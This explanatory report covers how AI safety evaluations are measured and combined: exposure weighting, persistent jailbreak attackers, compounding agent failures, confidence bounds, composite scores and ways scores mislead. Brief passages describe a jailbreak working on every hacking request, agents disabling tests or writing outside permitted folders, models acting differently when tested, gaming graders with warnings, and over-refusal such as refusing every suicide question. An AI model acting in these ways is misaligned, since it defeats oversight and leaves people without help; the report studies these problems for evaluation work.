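Researchers estimated how often Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, would give a harmful answer, using the mix of requests in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real requests. Multiplying the 2.2% it didn't refuse by 0.05% gives about one harmful answer in 90,000 requests. For hate speech, the model refused 95.1% of test requests, and the topic made up 0.14% of real requests, which gives about one in 15,000.

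Similar refusal rates can conceal large differences in exposure. The model refused 80.6% of requests involving violence and 84.8% of those involving sexual content, but the paper's estimates of exposure are 1.15% of all requests for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, about a tenfold difference. The two categories' shares of real requests seem to be swapped in the paper's table, because the printed shares do not produce these estimates. If the printed shares are correct, exposure is instead about six times higher for sexual content, which the refusal rates alone would not reveal either.

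A small improvement in a common category of requests can prevent more harm than a large one in a rare category. If a category makes up 5.9% of requests, raising its refusal rate by one percentage point prevents about twelve times as many harmful answers as a ten-point rise in a category that makes up 0.05%.

A failure rate that is tolerable in a small trial may be too high for a general release, because many more people will use the system. In Yu and colleagues' test for teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's service had 59% of the relevant users and Anthropic's had 3%. The estimate rests on several such assumptions and is not a count of teenagers who came to harm.

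Yu and colleagues also estimate the yearly cost of one kind of failure. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of tests in which users tried to trick it into reproducing copyrighted material. The researchers assumed that about 1% of 3.6 million yearly requests would be of this kind, that 0.2% of failures would lead to legal action, and that each case would cost about $32,000. That gives an expected cost on the order of $10,000 a year. Only the 0.6% comes from a safety test, and if any of the other figures were ten times higher, the expected cost would be too.

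Weighting by frequency alone can understate risk. Requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare in ordinary conversations, so a model that answered all of them would still have a tiny exposure rate. The calculation also has to account for severity and for people who will repeat a request until they get an answer.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can look for whatever still works rather than send an average request. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, all equally easy to use, and the developer closes nine. A test that tries each weakness once would show a 90% improvement. An attacker who tries them in random order would need five or six attempts on average to find the one that remains, whereas before the fixes his first attempt would have worked. If he publishes it, the next attacker needs only one attempt.

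OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, so if the failures were accidents, the harm would fall by almost four-fifths. For a persistent attacker, that proportional reduction shrinks with every attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, ten attempts would give the attacker a 59% chance of at least one success against Astra, and success would be almost certain against GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifty attempts against Astra would raise the chance to about 99%.

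Real attempts aren't independent. The attacker may learn from each refusal, but the developer may notice him and block his account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals and broader monitoring to users it considers high-risk, which could make repeated attempts harder. A test that counts refusals one request at a time does not measure this protection.

A refusal rate may also fail to reflect a jailbreak that works on every request. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Before that update, a high refusal rate against other jailbreaks would have offered little protection from anyone who knew this one.

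Partial progress still has value if it makes attacks harder. If the nine closed weaknesses were obvious but the tenth would take an expert several weeks to find, many attackers would give up. The effort a red team needs to get through measures this difficulty directly, and OpenAI's framework includes it as a kind of evidence. An increase in that effort from six hours to six weeks would be better evidence of reduced risk than an increase from 90% to 95% in the share of known attacks that fail.

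### Small failure rates in long tasks

AI agents may take hundreds or thousands of actions in a single task, so even a very low failure rate can add up. If each action is safe with probability s, and failures are independent, the chance that n actions in a row are all safe is sⁿ. For a task of 1,000 actions:

| Safe actions | Expected unsafe actions | Chance of no unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
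| 99.5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

If each action independently has a 99% chance of being safe, an agent will almost never finish a 1,000-action task without doing something unsafe. At 99.9%, it will still do something unsafe in about 63% of such tasks.

The value of an improvement depends on the harm an unsafe action causes. If each one causes a small, separate harm, such as a wrong entry in a spreadsheet, moving from 99% to 99.5% halves the damage. If a single unsafe action can cause a disaster, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the same improvement barely helps, because a disaster remains nearly certain. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that a minor early error can also cascade into actions with serious effects. But an agent that notices and reverses its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table.

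Compounding also helps explain why a dangerous ability can seem to arrive suddenly. If every step of a 32-step attack were equally difficult, a model that succeeds at 90% of individual steps would finish about 3% of its attacks. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 98% more than half. The steps in AISI's simulation vary in difficulty, but there too a modest improvement at each step can turn an attack that almost never succeeds into one that often does.

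### What a perfect result can support

Testers may see no failures at all and still have a model that fails too often. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, testers look for the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

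(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The equation therefore becomes np ≈ 3, or:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would be unsafe for the long tasks described above. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, so a model with no failures isn't clearly safer than a model with one.

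Expensive tests leave much more doubt. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs on The Last Ones, but its true completion rate could be as high as 26%. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. Its true failure rate there could still be as high as 22%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, accounts for this uncertainty in the rule for accepting a system. For critical errors, such as a wrong amount of money, the upper bound on the error rate must be within the limit, not just the observed rate. If the limit is 1%, a system with no errors in 100 trials fails, because its true error rate could be almost 3%. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method, but the rule gives developers a good reason to run more trials.

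The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. Lonkar notes that invoices from one supplier may share features, so a system that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly. Similarly, 300 dangerous requests may really be 30 requests in ten different wordings. If all ten wordings of a request always produce the same result, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. Running one request 300 times only measures how the model's responses to that request vary.

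The trials may also differ from real use. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed covered only known risks and that 68% used single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots. A test of unusually difficult requests may overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, while a test of old jailbreaks may understate what a new one can do. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. More trials of the same kind won't correct these errors.

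AISI's results on Zero Energy have similar limits. The testers switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The success rate under those conditions is therefore not an estimate of how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

### When a gain short of the threshold means lower risk

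The successor discussed earlier refuses 93 of 100 dangerous requests, up from 88 but short of the required 95. If the testers used a separate random sample of 100 requests for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the successor may be no better. With 1,000 requests for each model and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points, and the developer could be confident that the refusal rate had risen.

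Whether the risk has fallen depends on who makes the requests. If they come from ordinary users who run into harmful content by chance, and the test resembles what those users ask, they get about 40% fewer harmful answers, so the risk is lower even though the model misses the threshold. If the requests come from determined attackers, the developer first has to find out how hard it is to discover and reuse the remaining failures. If one easy jailbreak still works on most requests, the five extra refusals barely reduce the risk.

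If an agent can do irreversible damage, its developer should calculate the chance of a disaster over a whole task, because a lower failure rate per action may barely reduce that chance. In tests of dangerous abilities, a near miss already counts against release. A model that completes fewer steps of a simulated attack than its predecessor may still be unsafe, since it might get further with a larger budget or a person's help at the step where it stalled.

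## How separate measures are combined into one number

Before a release, a developer may have dozens of results like these, covering different dangers on different scales. The formula used to combine them into one number can determine whether the model passes. The hypothetical model introduced earlier scored 98, 96, 95 and 40 on four safety measures, and its release threshold was 80. Four common formulas give it overall scores of 82.3, 77.3, 40 and 0.

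### Four formulas applied to one model

The results are q₁, q₂ and so on, and their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on. The weights add up to 1, so four equally weighted measures each have a weight of 0.25.

The weighted arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. It multiplies each result by its weight and adds the products:

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + w₄q₄ = (98 + 96 + 95 + 40) / 4 = 82.3

The weighted geometric mean raises each result to the power of its weight and multiplies:

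q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ × q₃^w₃ × q₄^w₄ = (98 × 96 × 95 × 40)^0.25 = 77.3

Because the results are multiplied, one low result reduces the combined score more than it would in an ordinary average, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

The minimum is simply the lowest result, which is 40 here.

A gated score starts from any composite and multiplies it by 1 for each gate the model passes and by 0 for each gate it fails. If every measure must reach 80, the model passes three gates and fails one:

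82.3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

Only the arithmetic mean lets this model through. But the geometric mean is less strict than it looks, as becomes clear if the other three results are perfect:

| Formula | Score of the example model | Lowest result that still passes if the other three are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82.3 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 77.3 | 41 |
| Minimum | 40 | 80 |
| Gates at 80, multiplied by the arithmetic mean | 0 | 80 |

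If three of four measures score 100 and the combined score must be at least 80, the lowest passing score on the fourth measure depends on which mean is used. It is 20 for the arithmetic mean, from solving (300 + x) / 4 = 80, and about 41 for the geometric mean, from solving 100³ × x = 80⁴.

With either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, a low score on one measure matters less as the number of measures grows. With five equally weighted measures, a model can score 0 on one and still have an arithmetic mean of 80 if it scores 100 on the rest. With ten, it can score 11 on one and still have a geometric mean of 80. A developer that adds tests on which its model does well therefore lowers the scores the model needs on the other tests, even if the threshold stays at 80.

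The formulas also treat partial progress differently. If the developer raises the weak result from 40 to 60, the arithmetic mean rises to 87.3, the geometric mean to 85.6 and the minimum to 60, while the gated score stays at 0. The model now passes under the geometric mean even though its weakest result is still 20 points short, and raising that result to 46 would have been enough for it to pass.

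### Why every weighted average can hide a failure

A developer might try to prevent this by giving the most critical measure a large weight. Lonkar proves that no set of weights makes an arithmetic mean safe in this respect. The proof compares two imaginary systems:

1. Call the weight of the critical measure w. At least one other measure has some weight, so w is less than 1.
2. System A scores 0 on the critical measure and 100 on all the others. Its average is 100 × (1 − w).
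3. System B scores the same number, b, on every measure, so its average is b.
4. Choose a value of b above 0 but below 100 × (1 − w). System A now has the higher average, although it is worse on the critical measure.

Suppose system A scores 0 on the critical measure and 100 on all the others. If the critical measure has a weight of 0.25, system A averages 75 and ranks above a system that scores 70 on everything. If the weight is 0.9, system A averages only 10, but it still ranks above a system that scores 5 on everything. At that weight, perfect results on the other measures can make up for a shortfall of at most 11 points on the critical measure, but the other measures hardly affect the score, so there is little reason to include them.

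The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common among real systems. The geometric mean also allows them. A system with results of 100, 100, 100 and 30 scores 74, which ranks it above a system with 60 on every measure. Even the minimum can favor a system that is worse on one measure, if the other system has a still lower result on another. But the minimum does prevent a system from passing if any of its results is below the threshold.

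Lonkar concludes that a composite can rank systems once they have met every critical requirement, but should not determine whether they have met them. The paper's acceptance rule combines the two:

accept = [composite ≥ τ] × [U₁ ≤ η₁] × [U₂ ≤ η₂] × …

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is the lowest acceptable composite. Each U is the upper confidence bound on one kind of critical error, and each η is the highest rate of that error that the system's owner will accept.

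Every added gate requires more testing. A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with four gates the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 20%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, testers can allow each gate only 1.25%. If the limit on each error rate is 1%, each gate then requires about 440 trials without a failure instead of about 300.

### When a weighted sum is as strict as a gate

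Some safety filters add up warning signs instead of good results. Each detector has a weight, and the filter blocks an action if the weights of the detectors that fire total at least a set threshold. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared such sums with a stricter rule that blocks an action on any single warning.

A weighted sum blocks the same actions as the strict rule, under which any one detector can block an action, exactly when the threshold is no larger than the smallest weight. The weights then have no effect on the decision. Suppose three detectors have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.25, any one of them is enough to block an action. With a threshold of 0.30, an action that sets off only the third detector gets through. This condition assumes that detectors answer only yes or no, and that each one is sometimes the only one to fire.

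Zabolotnii took these weights and a threshold of 0.6 from an introductory example in the documentation of a company that sells evaluation software. That example adds up probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but it has the same weakness. If the software assigns an 85% probability that a message is asking for a password, the message scores 0.38 and gets through.

Zabolotnii tested this on an AI coding agent's proposals to write files. The 174 constructed cases consisted of 87 violations and 87 comparable harmless changes. The correct response was to block 63 of the violations, such as hiding a password in a file or writing outside the permitted folder, and to ask a person to review the other 24, such as switching off a software test.

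| Rule | Violations to block that got through (of 63) | Violations to review that got through (of 24) | Harmless changes refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning blocks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, threshold 0.6 | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, best setting found afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum with a threshold of 0.6 caught only seven violations, all of which had set off two detectors at once. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 matched the strict rule on every case, all with thresholds of 0.25 or lower.

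The strict rule's perfect record is partly due to Zabolotnii having improved the detectors after they missed seven of the same violations. For a fairer test, OpenAI's Codex wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases. The strict rule and the best weighted sum both let through the same 35 of 79 violations. Two of the 35 were faults in the test, and 17 were of kinds that the detectors were not meant to catch, such as dummy passwords. That left 16 of 62, about a quarter, including real-looking passwords inside database addresses and commands that switched off whole groups of tests.

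Neither a strict rule nor a weighted sum can stop a danger that no test detects, so a developer whose tests have large gaps may gain more from adding a test than from improving the formula. All of Zabolotnii's cases were artificial, so the proportions do not show how often real filters fail.

### Where weights come from and how much they matter

In a weighted average, weights work as exchange rates between measures, even though they look like statements of importance. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this point about indices in general, including those that rank countries. If honesty has a weight of 0.4 and privacy 0.2, a one-point gain on honesty offsets a two-point loss on privacy, however bad privacy already is. People who consider honesty twice as important as privacy may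 well reject that exchange.

Many schemes weight every test equally, which is less neutral than it seems because the score then depends on how the tests are divided up. A developer with three refusal tests and one privacy test gives refusals three-quarters of the total weight. Experts can instead set weights by the severity of each failure, as they did for the chatbot tests with teenagers in distress. Statistical methods can show which tests overlap, but not which failures do the most harm. Lonkar treats weights as decisions about risk, which the people responsible should make before they see the results.

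It matters when the weights are chosen, because a small change in them can reverse a close ranking. Suppose a second model scores 81, 81, 81 and 80. It meets the threshold on every measure, but its average is 80.8, below the first model's 82.3. If the developer raises the weight of the fourth measure from 25% to 28% and divides the rest equally, the second model scores 80.7 and the first 80.6. Someone who already knew the results could set the weights so that the model they preferred ranked first.

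How often a change in weights changes the winner depends on how close the competitors are. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (Baweja, 2026) simulated seven designs for satellite navigation and timing systems under normal conditions and four kinds of attack, scored them on seven measures, and drew 2,000 random sets of weights for each situation. Under normal conditions, the best designs were close, so a buyer would most need help choosing, and changing the weights changed the winner in 22% of draws. Under attack, one design was clearly ahead, and the winner changed in about 1% of draws.

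The random draws included some extreme weights that no analyst would choose. When Baweja kept the weights close to equal, the winner changed in only 0.4% of draws across all five situations. Disagreements about weights may matter little if the weights people would accept are roughly similar.

Using the lowest measure as the overall score avoids the need for weights, but the result still depends on the choice of test. Baweja also graded each design this way, on a scale from 0 to 4. The best design scored 3 under jamming but 0 under normal conditions, because nothing went wrong and it had no chance to show that it would recover. A developer that uses the minimum needs to distinguish a safeguard that failed from one that the test never triggered.

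### Making the measures comparable

Before combining results, a developer has to express them so that higher numbers are always better or always worse. If 4% of jailbreak attempts succeed and the model refuses 93% of dangerous requests, lower is better for the first number and higher is better for the second. The developer can make higher better for both by using the 96% of jailbreak attempts that fail.

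The same number of points may still represent very different improvements. Cutting a failure rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine in ten failures, but it raises a score out of 100 only from 99 to 99.9. Raising a mediocre privacy score from 60 to 65 adds more than five times as many points. A logarithmic scale may be fairer for rare but serious failures, because every tenfold reduction adds the same number of points.

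Measures on which models differ widely tend to dominate a ranking. If models score between 95 and 99 on refusals and between 20 and 80 on privacy, ranking them by an equally weighted average gives nearly the same order as ranking them by privacy alone.

Some measures conflict even when a higher score is better on each of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how strongly each model tends to give the desired answer, taking into account how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes between models.

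A model earned a point for refusing a harmful request on some benchmarks and for answering a harmless one on another, OR-Bench-Hard. Strict models refused more of both kinds of request, so models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

How to align these results depends on the composite's purpose. A developer measuring strictness has to reverse the OR-Bench-Hard result so that needless refusals raise the score, while one measuring overall quality has to leave it as it is, so that gains on one measure partly cancel losses on the other. Either way, the single number hides a trade-off that users would notice.

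Five of the eight benchmarks are refusal tests, and only one tests for needless refusals. A model that refused every request would score 100 on each of the five and 0 on the test for needless refusals. Its average across these six would be 83, which would meet a threshold of 80 even though the model would be useless.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. On this evidence, the eight tests do not all measure a single quality called "safety", so an average of their scores reflects a decision about what to value. The researchers warn that their names for the factors are summaries of statistical patterns. The number of factors is also uncertain, as one method they tried favoured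 two.

### A dashboard with adjustable formulas

One option is to let readers change the formula. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built an online index that sorts 19 public benchmarks under the four dangers in the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The index is an independent project by EuroSafeAI, not an official EU scheme, and does not certify that a model complies with the law.

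The researchers gave 18 models nearly 1,200 test items in several versions, such as rewordings and simulated workplace tasks. A reader can average the results over all versions of each item or count only the version on which the model did worst. The worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average 72, for example, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36.

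Part of this drop would occur with any model whose answers vary. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely, it would answer all five safely only 59% of the time. Some rewritten items may also have tested something different from the original. A human checker judged that 17% of sampled items, and a third of those on manipulation, no longer tested the same harm.

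The dashboard's worst-case view takes the lowest result for each item but still averages these across all items, so a model can fail badly on a few and still score well. Companies' overall scores also match the simple average of their scores for the four dangers. In the dashboard view that the paper reproduces, xAI and Z.ai have almost the same overall score, at 59.6 and 59.3, but xAI scores 71 for hacking and 41 for manipulation, while Z.ai scores 61 and 48.

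A slider lets readers decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The dashboard uses a weighted geometric mean, where s is the safety score, c is a capability score from 0 to 100 and w is the weight the reader chooses:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 55, while a weaker model has 72 and 15. If capability has no weight, the first model leads by 85 to 72. At a weight of 0.5, the weaker model leads by 78 to 62, and the order changes at about 0.21. The ranking changes because of how much the reader worries that a capable model could do more damage when it fails, not because either model behaves differently.

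Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The group was small and the answers were self-reported. Still, people who find a composite easy to read may not notice what it leaves out.

### Averages of letter grades

The dashboard also turns scores into fifteen letter grades, from F− to A+. A score of 73.5 earns a B+, while 73.3 and 67.5 both earn a B. The grades put the scores in order but show little about the distance between them. Averaging grades is questionable because it assumes that every step from one grade to the next is equally large.

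The first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, came out in December 2024 and had five grades. Most were based on a comparison with a reference system. A model was "good" if it gave between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference system, and "poor" if it gave more than three times as many. To be "excellent", it instead had to give unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time.

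Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers 2% of the time. One model is graded excellent on one hazard and poor on another, while a second model is graded good on both. Numbering the grades from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) gives both models an average of 3. But across the two hazards, the first model gives unsafe answers more than 3% of the time on average, and the second at most 3%. The first model's average grade would still be 3 if it gave unsafe answers 20% of the time on the hazard where it was graded poor.

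The Future of Life Institute's company index converts the grades for each subject to points and averages them. OpenAI's overall grade rose from C in July 2025 to C+ that December. In both editions, no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people. A company's overall grade can therefore improve while its grade in the subject that matters most to the institute remains close to failing.

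### A readiness score with a cap

The score in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* combines a geometric mean with the hard blocks mentioned earlier. It covers four areas: how the agent behaves in tests, the quality of the instructions and information it works with, evidence of legal compliance, and the organisation's control over the agent. An agent needs 65 points for the verdict "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready". A hard block caps the score at 64.

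This kind of cap hides progress. If a blocked agent's mean rises from 70 to 78, its official score stays at 64. The software therefore also reports the uncapped mean, so engineers can see whether successive versions are improving.

The paper tested the score on twelve combinations of model, industry and working instructions. It calculated each score from one set of tests and then used different tests to decide whether the agent passed or failed. Two of the agents had the same score:

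| Agent | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Control | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, weak model | 52 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 52 | Fail |
| Finance, mid-level model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 72 | Pass |

The agent that failed has a higher arithmetic mean, calculated here from the paper's figures, than the agent that passed, because the failing agent's good paperwork made up for its poor behaviour. Their geometric means are equal, and only the minimum puts them in the right order.

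In the paper's detailed results, all eight agents that failed scored 52 or less for behaviour and all four that passed scored 96 or more, so behaviour alone separated them perfectly. This does not match the paper's claim that behaviour alone ranked failing agents below passing ones in 80% of comparisons, compared with 98% for the full score. The cap never changed a score, because every agent with a hard block already had a mean below 57. The experiment therefore gives little support for adding the other three areas or the cap, though both may be justified on other grounds. The experiment was also small, and its author is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which shares its name with the software.

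### Leaving safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the mean of its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, which is how well the agent copes with faults and changed wording. They leave safety out of this mean. Two of their measures describe the path an agent takes through a task, so they average these two before including them in the consistency score, to avoid double counting.

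They report safety separately because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three results, behaves safely in 99% of tasks, and causes the worst kind of harm in the other 1%. Their formula subtracts the risk from 1, so the agent's safety score is 0.99. If safety counted as a fourth equal part, the agent's overall score would be 0.8475. An otherwise identical agent that never caused harm would score 0.85, which is the same when both are rounded to two decimal places.

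Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. This keeps a rare disaster from being hidden by the average, but the overall score then contains no information about safety. Someone who compares agents by that score alone could unknowingly choose the more dangerous one.

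## How a safety score can rise while the danger does not fall

Even a sensible formula gives a misleading total if its inputs improve for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The score may have risen because the model became less harmful, or because the test rewards the wrong thing, the developer picked a version that scored well by chance, or someone changed how results are counted.

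### A model that refuses everything

Many safety tests count refusals, which are easy to recognise and add up. But on some subjects, a refusal can itself do harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It scores well, yet it leaves someone in a crisis without support or directions to human help. Raising a model's refusal rate on such questions from 90% to 100% would improve its score but might make it more dangerous.

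In 2023, Anthropic described a version of this problem that it had met during months of work on a benchmark for social bias. Some of its models scored 0, which means no bias in either direction. Staff took this for progress until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not.

The remedy is to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as errors. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls for tests that measure both, at several levels of severity. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index in December 2026 that counts both for a few severe harms. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how it gives each model harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless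 ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average (an invented figure), a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that handled 80% of each kind of request correctly would score 80.

Developers have also changed what they train for. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* discusses a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a pupil or from someone building a bomb. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely can in such cases, instead of choosing between full help and a refusal. A test that counts only refusals would mark a safe partial answer as a failure, so the score could fall while the model became safer. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong protection against truly harmful requests.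 A refusal rate for harmful requests would not have shown this improvement.

A test can measure the right behaviour and still cover too little of it. The new index deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the correct response depends on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point, but people who see only a "safety" score may not know that a model could score higher on the index while becoming more manipulative.

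Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking, for every result, what the testers measured and which claims that supports. For example, finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is a different task from helping a person whose experiment has failed. If developers trained a model to do badly at the first task, its danger score would fall, but it might still be good at the second. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings.

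Anthropic's November recommendations deal with one common gap of this kind, which is testing a model with only a single question. In Kumari's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

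### Capability in disguise

A safety score can also rise because the model has become better at almost everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety. They checked safety benchmarks for this in three steps:

1. They collected the results of dozens of language models on ordinary capability tests, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
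2. They reduced these results to one capability score per model with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. This one score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.
3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

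Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgements, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, followed capability almost perfectly because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure of that match was only weakly related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for weapons, the more capable models looked less safe.

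An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. But the developer would probably have got the same improvement by building a bigger model without any work on safety, and the extra capability could also make the model better at hacking. A composite with several such tests would then rise as the model became more dangerous.

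Later research suggests that this criticism applies to some safety tests much more than to others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that truthfulness had little to do with refusal strictness, so a model that improves on TruthfulQA through general ability will not necessarily refuse more harmful requests. However, none of their eight benchmarks tests capability, so their results do not show how much of the truthfulness factor is general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, while leaving general capability largely unchanged, so capability cannot explain those gains.

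The obvious countermeasure is to report safety and capability together, as Artificial Analysis does in a chart that plots its safety index against its measure of intelligence. A developer could go further and count only the safety improvement that capability does not predict. Suppose that, across existing models, a 10-point gain in capability usually comes with a 6-point gain on a truthfulness test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 7 in truthfulness, the developer would count only one point of the truthfulness gain.

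### The best of ten versions

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that tests best. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen version's score overstates how good it is, because the score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions. Their true safety varies with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. The test adds random noise that also has a standard deviation of 2 points, about what one would expect from 400 independent requests when a model handles 80% of them safely. If both follow a bell curve, the spread of the observed scores is:

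√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best version therefore appears to lead the average version by:

1.54 × 2.83 ≈ 4.4 points

True differences account for half of the variance in the scores, since 2² / (2² + 2²) = 0.5. So on average, half of the winner's lead, about 2.2 points, is real and the rest is luck. If the average version has a true score of 77 and the release threshold is 80, the winner will typically score about 81.4 and pass, although its true score is about 79.2.

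Larger tests reduce the problem:

| Independent requests | Noise (points) | Apparent lead of the best of ten | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

With 1,600 requests, the winner's score is less impressive but the winner is better, because the developer more often picks one of the better versions. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 different items for single-question tests but only 100 for complex conversations. A developer who chooses among ten versions with a 100-item test should expect most of the winner's lead to disappear.

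Testing the winner again with fresh questions removes the bias, provided that the developer reports the second score and does not go back and choose again. The clearest public case of a developer testing many versions comes from a capability ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. There is less evidence about safety tests, since developers rarely say how many versions they tried.

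### Training toward the test

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. But if every round uses the same questions, the fixes may do little beyond improving the answers to those questions. A developer might train a model on a thousand published jailbreaks until it resists 99% of them, while new jailbreaks work as well as they would have before the training.

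Test questions sometimes appear in the training data, a fault called contamination, and the model scores well by recognising them. A model may also learn what kinds of answers the grader scores highly. Developers often use another AI model as the grader. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that such a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. Training against this grader could produce a model that adds more warnings but gives away just as much harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts and using new and varied questions.

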